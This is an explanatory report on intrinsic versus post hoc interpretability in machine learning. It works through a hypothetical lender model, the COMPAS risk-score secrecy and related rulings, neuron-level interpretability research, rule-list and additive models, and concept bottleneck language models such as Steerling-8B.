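# Intrinsic and post hoc interpretability, and where distillation falls between them

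## Models that are understandable and models that are explained

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Some researchers restrict a model, before training, to a form that a person can read, such as a short set of rules. This approach is usually called intrinsic interpretability. Others train whichever model predicts best and then use a separate method to explain its behaviour, which is usually called post hoc explanation. Some systems combine the two approaches. The clearest case is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. When the student is readable and the teacher is not, it is unclear which name fits.

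People want this understanding for different reasons. In the textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability*, Christoph Molnar (2025) describes a loan applicant turned down by a machine-learning system, who needs some justification for the prediction to contest the decision. The maker of a medical device has to convince a regulator that the model inside it works as intended, and a developer may only be trying to find a bug.

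### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function that takes in numbers and returns a prediction. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write it as f_θ(x), where x stands for the inputs, which practitioners call features, and θ for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. Training sets the parameters from past data. A lender's features might be an applicant's income and debt, and its past data a file of old loans showing who repaid. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions match that file about as well as the form of the function allows, and then the parameters stay fixed. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is also a model, with a constant that physicists had to measure. Gambhir and colleagues hold that machine-learned models differ from classical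 models like this one only in size.

A hypothetical lender uses a model that sorts applicants into four groups of equal size and gives everyone in a group the same probability of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose probability is 0.45 or above.

| Income | Debt | Repayment probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.50 | Approve |
| Low | High | 0.10 | Refuse |
| High | Low | 0.90 | Approve |
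| High | High | 0.80 | Approve |

High debt cuts the probability by 0.40 for low-income applicants but by only 0.10 for high-income applicants. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In *Feature Interaction*, Molnar splits a similar table of house prices into a constant, an effect for each feature and a leftover term for the interaction. The same method works here. The low-income, low-debt group starts at 0.50, high debt subtracts 0.40 and high income adds 0.40, so without an interaction an applicant with both would have a probability of 0.50. The table gives 0.80, so the interaction term is 0.30.

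Several kinds of model could produce these four numbers, and some are much easier for a person to follow than others. A decision tree is a series of conditions on the features. An input passes from one condition to the next until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Sokol's *Decision Trees* describes the prediction at a leaf as the average or most common outcome among the training cases that reached it. The lender's tree would test income first and then debt, and its four leaves would hold the four probabilities. Anyone can trace the refusal through the tree. The applicant had a low income and high debt, and one in ten past borrowers with both repaid.

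A weighted sum multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds the results to a constant. With two features the formula is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, a small case of the general form in *Linear regression*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes. The weights and the constant are the parameters. If "high" counts as 1 and "low" as 0, the weight on debt is what high debt does to the prediction, for every applicant alike. That makes the model easy to read, and it also prevents the model from matching the lender's table, since one weight cannot be −0.40 for some applicants and −0.10 for others. A modeller can get round this by adding a third feature that equals 1 only when income and debt are both high:

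probability = 0.50 + 0.40 × income − 0.40 × debt + 0.30 × (income × debt)

This gives all four numbers exactly, but the modeller had to think of adding the extra term. The LMU Munich lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* list having to specify interactions by hand as a drawback of linear models.

A neural network can learn interactions that nobody specified. It passes the features through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them and applies a non-linear function to the result. But the individual parameters no longer have a meaning of their own. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, sees no chance that a person could follow the exact path from input to output. Even a tiny network could reproduce the lender's table as exactly as the tree does, but a reader would still struggle to find the rule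 "debt matters more when income is low" in its weights.

### The textbook distinction

The chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, in an earlier edition of Molnar's book, draws the distinction in the form most later writers repeat. Interpretability is intrinsic when it comes from restricting the model's complexity, and post hoc when it comes from methods that analyse the model after training. Short decision trees and sparse linear models (weighted sums in which most of the weights are zero) are intrinsically interpretable. The chapter's example of a post hoc method is permutation feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows, without examining the model's internals. If shuffling debt among the lender's applicants makes the predictions much worse, the model depends heavily on debt.

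According to the current edition, the restriction applies to the training algorithm, which must search only among models that people can read. For example, ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum, can only return a weighted sum. A post hoc method restricts nothing and leaves the model unchanged.

The intrinsic and post hoc routes risk different kinds of error. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) separates predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. The intrinsic route, which the paper calls "model-based", restricts the choice of models, and this can lower predictive accuracy. Post hoc analysis does not change the predictions, but it can misdescribe what the model has learned, and this risk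 grows with the model's complexity.

According to the Munich slides, even a linear model can be hard to understand if it has many features and interactions, and so can a very deep decision tree. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues report in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* that a tree's interpretability depends critically on its size and the depth of its leaves. Molnar would call only the shortest trees and sparsest regressions "entirely interpretable", "if at all". In larger models of these kinds, a reader can still interpret individual coefficients in a regression with hundreds of features, or follow the chain of conditions behind a single prediction in a huge tree.

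Post hoc methods can also be applied to models that are not opaque. Permutation importance, for example, works on a decision tree as well as on a neural network. "Intrinsic" describes a property of a model and "post hoc" describes a procedure carried out on one, so the same model can be both intrinsically interpretable and explained post hoc. This is partly why the border between the two categories is disputed, and Sokol and Vogt call it vague.

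### Words that change meaning between authors

Papers in this field often define the same terms differently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) compares conflicting definitions from thirteen earlier works. Tim Miller equates interpretability with explainability. Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models with a constrained form, and uses "explainable" for work that builds a second model to explain a black box. For Zachary Lipton, "transparency" concerns how the model works, while Berente and colleagues use it for the owner's willingness to disclose.

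Some of these usages contradict each other. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as understanding a model's structure, and explainability as connecting that structure to scientific knowledge, so by their definitions one must interpret a model at least in part before explaining it. On Rudin's usage, the models that need explaining are the ones that are not interpretable. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) draws a different distinction, in which interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability gives insight into the model.

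Specialists are just as divided when interviewed. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen people who work on explaining language-processing systems, ten from industry and five from universities. Seven thought "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. Ten took explainability to mean accounting for a system's output regardless of its internal workings, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding those workings. The academic researchers varied more in their terms than the practitioners did, though fifteen people are too few to establish how the field uses the words.

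In this report, a model has *intrinsic interpretability* if people can understand it because of how its makers built it. Other authors call this "inherent", "ante hoc" or "by-design" interpretability. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour produced by a separate method after training. A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow because it is too complicated, its owner keeps it secret, or both. "Explainable" and "transparent" have too many meanings to be very useful, and are best left to authors who define them.

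### What an explanation can get right or wrong

An explanation can fail on faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, or on comprehensibility, which is how well a given person can follow it. Suppose the lender tells its applicants, "We refuse people with high debt." Everyone can follow that, but it is false, because the model gives applicants with high debt and high income a probability of 0.80 and the lender approves them. If the lender's model were instead a large network and the lender published every weight in it, that explanation would be complete and correct but too hard for any applicant to follow and use.

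An unfaithful explanation is hard to catch because it can be convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Testing whether explanations improve people's work doesn't establish faithfulness either. In another hypothetical case, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement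 should not be used to measure faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

The problem is now an everyday one because language models write out reasons for their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people often found such reasons persuasive even when the answer was wrong. It also notes that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, which is the kind that helps someone trying to repair the model.

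Comprehensibility depends on the reader. Molnar, in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, calls it "the elephant in the room", extremely important but hard to define or measure. One rough measure counts the parts of an explanation, such as its rules or non-zero weights. Another tests whether people can use the explanation to predict the model's behavior. Murdoch and colleagues observe that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, and that these interpretations can be consistent with one another.

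When the explanation is itself a model, we can also measure its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the model it imitates. (Usage varies here too, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that what one paper calls robustness another may call stability, or even fidelity.) Fidelity is easier to measure than faithfulness, but it is a risky substitute because models with matching outputs can compute them in quite different ways. The lender's table is an example. If the lender's real model is a network, the tree and the formula with the extra term both match it perfectly on all four groups. Yet the tree tests conditions in sequence, the formula adds up weighted terms, and the network may compute its answer in some third way.

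Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, or predictions for similar inputs, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. For the refused applicant with low income and high debt, a faithful local explanation is that with low debt the probability would have been 0.50, enough for approval. This does not apply to an applicant with high income and high debt, whom the lender would approve at either level of debt. A global explanation might give the average effect of high debt across all applicants. Since the four groups are equally common, that average is a drop of 0.25, halfway between the drops of 0.40 and 0.10 at the two income levels. The average is correct, but it is not the effect of debt for any applicant in the table.

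## How complexity and secrecy make a model hard to understand

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are proprietary. The two kinds pose different problems for anyone studying the model.

Outsiders can study a published model even if it is complicated, because they know its variables and form and can examine its parts. If a model is secret, they may not even be able to run test cases on it, however simple it is. Rudin adds that secrecy can encourage complexity, because a competitor could work out a very sparse secret model from its outputs. The owner therefore has an incentive to make the model more complicated than the task requires.

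*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them. Technical illiteracy has no counterpart in Rudin's scheme because it is a fact about the reader. The lender's formula with its interaction term fully describes the model to anyone comfortable with school algebra, but it is useless to an applicant who is not. Teaching or a patient adviser can help that applicant understand it. A model is complicated in Rudin's sense only when experts cannot follow it either.

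A model can be complex, secret, both or neither. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2020) reports that some US states use transparent arithmetic scores, while others buy commercial tools such as COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Some language model developers publish their models' weights, and others sell only access.

| | Simple enough for a trained person to follow | Too complicated for anyone to follow |
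|---|---|---|
| Published | A state's arithmetic score. Readers may need training, but nothing else. | A language model with public weights, such as Gemma 3. Disclosure has already happened. What remains is to analyse the model or replace it with a simpler one. |
| Secret | COMPAS, if its documentation is right. Disclosure would be enough. | A language model that its owner offers only through an interface. Disclosure would let outsiders start analysing it. |

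Publishing a model removes the secrecy, but the model is still just as complex.

### What makes a model complicated

A model can be complicated in several ways, and the simplest is to have many parts. Rudin cites an old estimate from psychology that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. A weighted sum of 400 features is far beyond that. But the size of the whole model matters less when each decision uses only a little of it. Rudin imagines a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of past missed payments. The lender can still justify a refusal by naming a condition the applicant met.

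The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. The lender's two features allow one interaction. Ten features allow 45 interactions between pairs and 1,013 among groups of two or more. A table like the lender's would need 1,024 rows for ten yes-or-no features and more than a million for twenty. Most of those interactions may be negligible in a given model, but a neural network's structure doesn't guarantee that.

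Depth makes a decision tree less difficult to understand than a network, because a reader can follow one chain of conditions in the tree and ignore the rest. Each unit in a network works on the outputs of units below it, so to say what a unit in the tenth layer responds to, a reader first has to know what the units in the ninth layer do, and so on down to the input features. Rudin calls deep networks "highly recursive" and gives this as the reason they tend to be too complicated to comprehend.

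A patient reader could in principle still work through a deep network unit by unit if each unit represented something. For several years, most researchers believed that individual units did not represent anything.

### Neurons that mix concepts

Each neuron in a network outputs a single number, its activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Instead of studying neurons directly, many researchers therefore trained a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations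 as a larger set of units that mix fewer concepts. This meant they were studying an approximation of the network.

In 2026 several groups reported evidence against this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with a sparse autoencoder's units. In October *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that the field had misread its original evidence, which Cammarata had helped to find in 2019. That evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. A re-examination found that no later neuron read the combination.

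Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with more recent architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original network, but 99 to 100% were in the new one. In smaller versions, neurons covered coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the unrelated combinations that superposition would predict. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing could be explained by how the neurons had developed. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

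The 90% figure is uncertain, as Cammarata admits, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports stricter tests on a newer model of the same family. This newer model is a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that would make a neuron fire from random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing it, so even a good description left out about a quarter of what the neuron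 did. The researchers accept that some neurons mix concepts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model fires on a passage about password cracking and on a passage about the Gospels, so it seems to mix unrelated concepts. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a narrower result than Cammarata's, since a neuron could add unrelated concepts in different cases without ever adding both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally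 represent concepts related to the fact.

Readable units do not make a readable model if there are too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. The post also found that Goodfire's own test model looks less sparse when the sub-network that is always switched on is included. Under Goodfire's rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% for the experts alone.

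The evidence that neurons mostly have one job is now fairly strong, at least in the models these groups examined. If this holds, large networks are hard to understand mainly because of the number of parts and the ways they combine, which go well beyond Rudin's seven items. The evidence still covers only open models. testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders have no idea whether the techniques apply to laboratories' models with non-public architectures.

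### COMPAS, a simple model that its owner keeps secret

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, sells it to courts and prison authorities across the United States, which use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. It uses criminal records and questionnaire answers to produce scores from 1 to 10, including separate scores for the risk of any new crime and the risk of a violent crime. Experts designed it from surveys and criminological theory, without a standard machine-learning algorithm.

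*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reproduces a formula for the violent-crime score from the company's guide for practitioners. Like the lender's model, the formula is a weighted sum, but with a few more terms. It combines the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and three subscales, for history of violence, education and work, and past failures to comply with supervision. The guide leaves out the weights and does not explain how the answers combine into subscales. Based on this documentation, Rudin judges that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it.

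That judgement relies on the documentation, which may be wrong. In records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found signs that the effect of age follows a curve, not the straight line in the printed formula. This matters because ProPublica's audit of COMPAS for racial bias had also made assumptions about age. Northpointe answered that the formula was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, "It is an equation!" A model with a curve for age would still be quite readable, but outsiders had to infer the curve from thousands of scores because they couldn't see the code, which would have settled the matter.

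Secrecy also makes clerical errors harder to catch. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS and supposes that people enter 1% of them incorrectly. If the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one (1 − 0.99^130).

This overstates how often a mistake would affect the risk score, because most of the 137 items on the questionnaire concern a defendant's needs, such as drug treatment. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, written against a different paper that made a similar count, says the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues later acknowledged that the violent-crime score uses at most 26 of the items. The two counts are compatible if some of equivant's inputs are subscales that combine several answers. With 26 entries, the same arithmetic gives 1 − 0.99^26, so about 23% of forms would still have a mistake in at least one of them,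 and a defendant who finds a mistake cannot work out how much it changed the score.

### What courts and legislators require

The best-known legal challenge to this arrangement is *State v. Loomis*. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, referring at the hearing to a COMPAS assessment that put him at high risk. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the score was one of several considerations and the judge was free to discount it. But it required reports containing a COMPAS score to carry written warnings for the judge, including one that the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.

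The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, finds it ironic that the court relied on the judge's discretion, because the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. A judge who does not know how many points a defendant received for age cannot sensibly decide how many to take off for a place on a drug treatment programme. The judge can ignore the score or more or less accept it, and if the judge accepts it, the secret formula determines the decision. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

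Northpointe said in its defence that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. If so, COMPAS is a black box to defendants but not to the agencies that use it, and whether a model is secret depends on who is trying to understand it. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent. A patent would let the company stop competitors from copying the formula while allowing defendants to read it.

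European law gives the person affected a stronger position. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court held that a complex formula would not satisfy this, because she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and the lender could give its refused applicant the same kind of local explanation.

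A company that claims its method is a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's in that particular case. The ruling therefore deals with both kinds of black box, since it also bars a company from complying by publishing something incomprehensible.

Years before the ruling, Rudin complained that European law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness, though the court did not say how to test for it. Rudin also doubts that telling people what would have changed the result is enough for high-stakes decisions. Several changes, such as paying off debt or finding a better-paid job, may each reverse a loan refusal, and the lender does not know which would be easiest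 for a given applicant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The request goes to whoever used the system, which may be a bank that bought its model from someone else and knows little about it.

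The Act's main duties for the systems in Annex III are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Banks were pleased with the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the EU gained time but changed little else. It is less certain whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Article 86 is one of the Act's remedies, separate from the duties on makers and users of high-risk systems, but it applies only to those systems and may be hard to enforce while the rules for them are on hold.

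### Language models that hide their reasoning

The largest commercial language models are complicated and secret. Their owners keep the weights on private servers, and customers send in text and receive text back. Customers can still run as many test cases as they will pay for, which a defendant with a COMPAS score cannot do.

Many of these models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that text seems a natural place to look for an explanation. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look presentable. A rival with the raw text could train its own model on it, which is a form of distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek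 chose to show the full reasoning of its R1 model and also published the model's weights.

A user who sees only the summary is two steps away from the computation, because the summary may misrepresent the reasoning text, and the reasoning text may leave out much of what the network computed. Publishing the raw text would let people check the summary against it, but they would still have to study the 286,000 neurons per token to learn how the weights produced the text.

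### The case for secrecy

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping their models secret. Rudin and colleagues concede that COMPAS took years of theoretical and empirical work, and few companies would pay for such work if competitors could immediately copy the result. Rudin also concedes that the company BreezoMeter might not have developed its air-quality model if it had been forced to make the model transparent. But during the 2018 California wildfires, Google used that model to tell people that the air was ideal for outdoor activities, while residents were reporting ash on their cars. Because the model was secret, outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

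Rudin mainly replies that the investment is often unnecessary. On the Broward County data, a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS. Where such a model exists, Rudin would forbid the sale of a black box for certain high-stakes decisions, and would pay the developers of the readable model a lump sum in place of licence fees. Under a milder proposal, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from work that benefits society.

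This reply is convincing for predicting reoffending, and probably for credit, because a readable competing model exists and people can inspect it. It is much weaker against the developer of a large language model. Nobody has a readable model that can do the same work, so the developer can still argue that without secrecy, investment would fall and nothing could replace the models that were lost.

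The other common argument is that people will game a model once they know how it works. Rudin answers that a score which people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, people raise it by becoming more creditworthy, and everyone gains when they know how. This works for debt, since an applicant who pays off debt is better able to repay a loan. It fails for features that only correlate with repayment. Suppose a lender found that people who apply at midnight default more often, and added the hour of application to its model. Once the model was public, the same people would apply at noon and default just as often. Rudin could say that the hour doesn't belong in the model, but removing it may make the model less accurate. Rudin also notes that the variables in a purely predictive model need not be causes of the outcome.

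How much people can game a model therefore depends on what information it uses. Fraudsters and spammers study the filters that stop them and deliberately change their behaviour, so a company has good reason not to publish a filter's exact rules. Defendants are less able to do this because they cannot change their age or the date of their first arrest, though they could slant their answer to a question on the COMPAS form about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage.

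## How models are made understandable by construction

Rudin's proposals for replacing secret models work only if someone can train a readable model that predicts about as well. One way to do this is to restrict the training algorithm to readable forms, as described earlier. Another is to penalize a model for its size as well as its mistakes during training.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

For models made of logical conditions, Rudin combines both ideas in one quantity, which the training algorithm tries to make as small as possible:

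(share of training cases that f misclassifies) + λ × size(f)

The model f must come from a chosen family, such as decision trees. Its size is the number of conditions it contains or, for a tree, the number of leaves. The constant λ is the penalty for each condition or leaf. When λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is justified only if it reduces the share of misclassified cases by at least one percentage point.

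Suppose the lender's file holds 400 old loans, 100 from each of the four groups, and the borrowers repaid at exactly the rates in its table. Each leaf of a decision tree predicts either repayment or default.

| Tree | Leaves | Misclassified loans | Total when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split, everyone repays | 1 | 170 of 400 | 0.425 + 0.01 = 0.435 |
| Split on income | 2 | 90 of 400 | 0.225 + 0.02 = 0.245 |
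| Split on income, then on debt | 4 | 90 of 400 | 0.225 + 0.04 = 0.265 |

The two-leaf tree has the lowest total. Splitting again on debt prevents no mistakes, because half of the low-income, low-debt borrowers repaid and either prediction is wrong for 50 of them. But the two-leaf tree gives all low-income applicants the same repayment rate, 0.30. A lender that kept its cut-off of 0.45 would start refusing those with low debt, whom it approves under the full table because their rate there is 0.50. The first term counts only wrong yes-or-no predictions, not the difference between a rate of 0.50 and a rate of 0.10. A lender that needs probabilities should use a different measure of error in that term.

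Finding the lowest total is hard. Older algorithms such as CART, from 1984, add one condition at a time, keep whichever helps most at that step, and prune afterwards. Rudin warns that methods of this kind may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Checking every possible model is no alternative, since even a fairly small dataset allows far too many. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) solves the problem for lists of if-then rules. It relies on theorems that rule out large groups of candidate lists at once, and on data structures that avoid repeating calculations. On the Broward County data it found the best list in under a minute:

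- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is only a default, so the list has a size of three. This list matched COMPAS, with similar rates of true and false positives. Anyone can work out its prediction for a given defendant by hand. For example, it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. People may well object to that difference, and because the rule is visible, they can do so before a court uses it.

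Scoring systems, which are weighted sums with few terms and whole-number weights, are another old form of model that algorithms can now produce. In 1928 the criminologist Burgess gave offenders points for traits such as being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", and doctors have since drawn up hundreds of medical scores by hand. The RiskSLIM algorithm chooses each weight from the whole numbers from −10 to 10, with a penalty of λ for each nonzero weight. With ten features there are 21¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 17 trillion. Fitting an ordinary model and rounding its weights is much quicker, but Rudin reports that it tends to give inaccurate scores. RiskSLIM's score for the risk of arrest within three years has five terms, each worth 1 or −1 points.

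### Additive models

Rule lists divide people abruptly. A man with no record moves from one prediction to the other on his 21st birthday. An additive model can change more gradually:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here b is a constant, p is the number of features, and each fⱼ is a function of one feature, which the training algorithm learns as a curve or a series of small steps. For yes-or-no outcomes, designers usually pass the sum through a fixed S-shaped function that turns it into a probability. A weighted sum is the special case in which every function is a straight line. An additive model can also fit patterns that a weighted sum can't, such as a risk of arrest that falls steeply in a person's twenties and then levels off.

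A reader can plot each function, so the whole model fits on p graphs. To reproduce a prediction, the reader takes one value from each graph and adds them up. Designers can also impose what they already know, for example by requiring that the curve for debt never rises.

This form cannot represent interactions between features. In the lender's table each feature has only two values, so an additive model fits no better than a weighted sum. The closest fit by least squares gives the four groups probabilities of 0.425, 0.175, 0.975 and 0.725, in the order of the original table. Each is off by only 0.075, but that moves the first group from 0.50 to below the cut-off, so the lender would again refuse low-income applicants with low debt.

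The usual remedy is to add a few functions of two features, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can inspect as a coloured grid. One term for income and debt reproduces the lender's table exactly. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of features, so the algorithm has to select only a few to keep the model readable.

Correlated features cause a different problem. If nearly everyone with a high income also has low debt, the algorithm cannot separate the two effects using the data, and quite different pairs of curves may predict repayment equally well. The pair it returns accurately describes the model but may mislead a reader who takes it as an explanation of why people repay loans.

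### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

All of these methods need features that mean something to a person, and a single pixel does not. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, deal with this by adding a step between the input and the answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the design as

x → c → y

where x is the input, c is a list of scores for concepts that people have named, and y is the answer. A network that reads knee X-rays might first score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint", and a weighted sum of those scores might then give the severity of arthritis. The designers need training images with labels for the concepts as well as for the answer, because training penalises errors in both.

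A doctor can see how much each concept added to the result, correct a score that looks wrong, and recalculate. However, an ordinary network still scores the concepts from the image, so the doctor can see that it detected bone spurs but not how it did so.

The names can also be misleading, because a score may carry information that its name does not cover. Researchers call this leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" whose score also encodes gender. Leakage arises because training rewards the network for passing on anything that improves the answer, and a single number can encode more than one thing. In the X-ray example, the network might score visible bone spurs at 0.90 in older patients and 0.95 in younger ones, so the score the doctor reads as "bone spurs" would also reflect age. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, because changing the score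 would still change the answer by exactly the amount the weights imply.

Koh and colleagues prevented this by training the two steps separately and giving the second step the true concept labels in place of the network's scores. The first step is then trained only to predict the concepts, so training no longer pushes it to encode extra information in its scores. But useful information missing from the list of concepts can no longer reach the answer, and no fixed list covers everything a language model needs to write text. Later designs added a second channel for unnamed concepts that the network learns. This recovers the missing information, but part of the answer then depends on concepts that people didn't define.

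### Steerling-8B

The largest test of this design is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its developer, the company Guide Labs, released it in February 2026. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, so all the results below are the developer's own.

Guide Labs first made its own list of concepts because no existing list suited the task. One had 40,000 entries, but they were single words, which cannot capture broader ideas. Others covered only narrow subjects or had entries that might be meaningless to people. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with their topics, style and purpose, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped the tags by meaning, and a language model named each group. Repeatedly merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad themes to narrow technical ideas. A smaller model then labelled the whole training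 corpus, more than a trillion tokens, with these concepts.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and generates text in blocks of 64. At each position the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and a final layer turns it into a score for every possible token. Guide Labs inserted a concept module just before that layer. It divides the hidden state into three parts:

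h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of the named concepts, and u is a similar sum over about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned. The residual, ε, is what remains. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the individual concepts and the residual. The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters.

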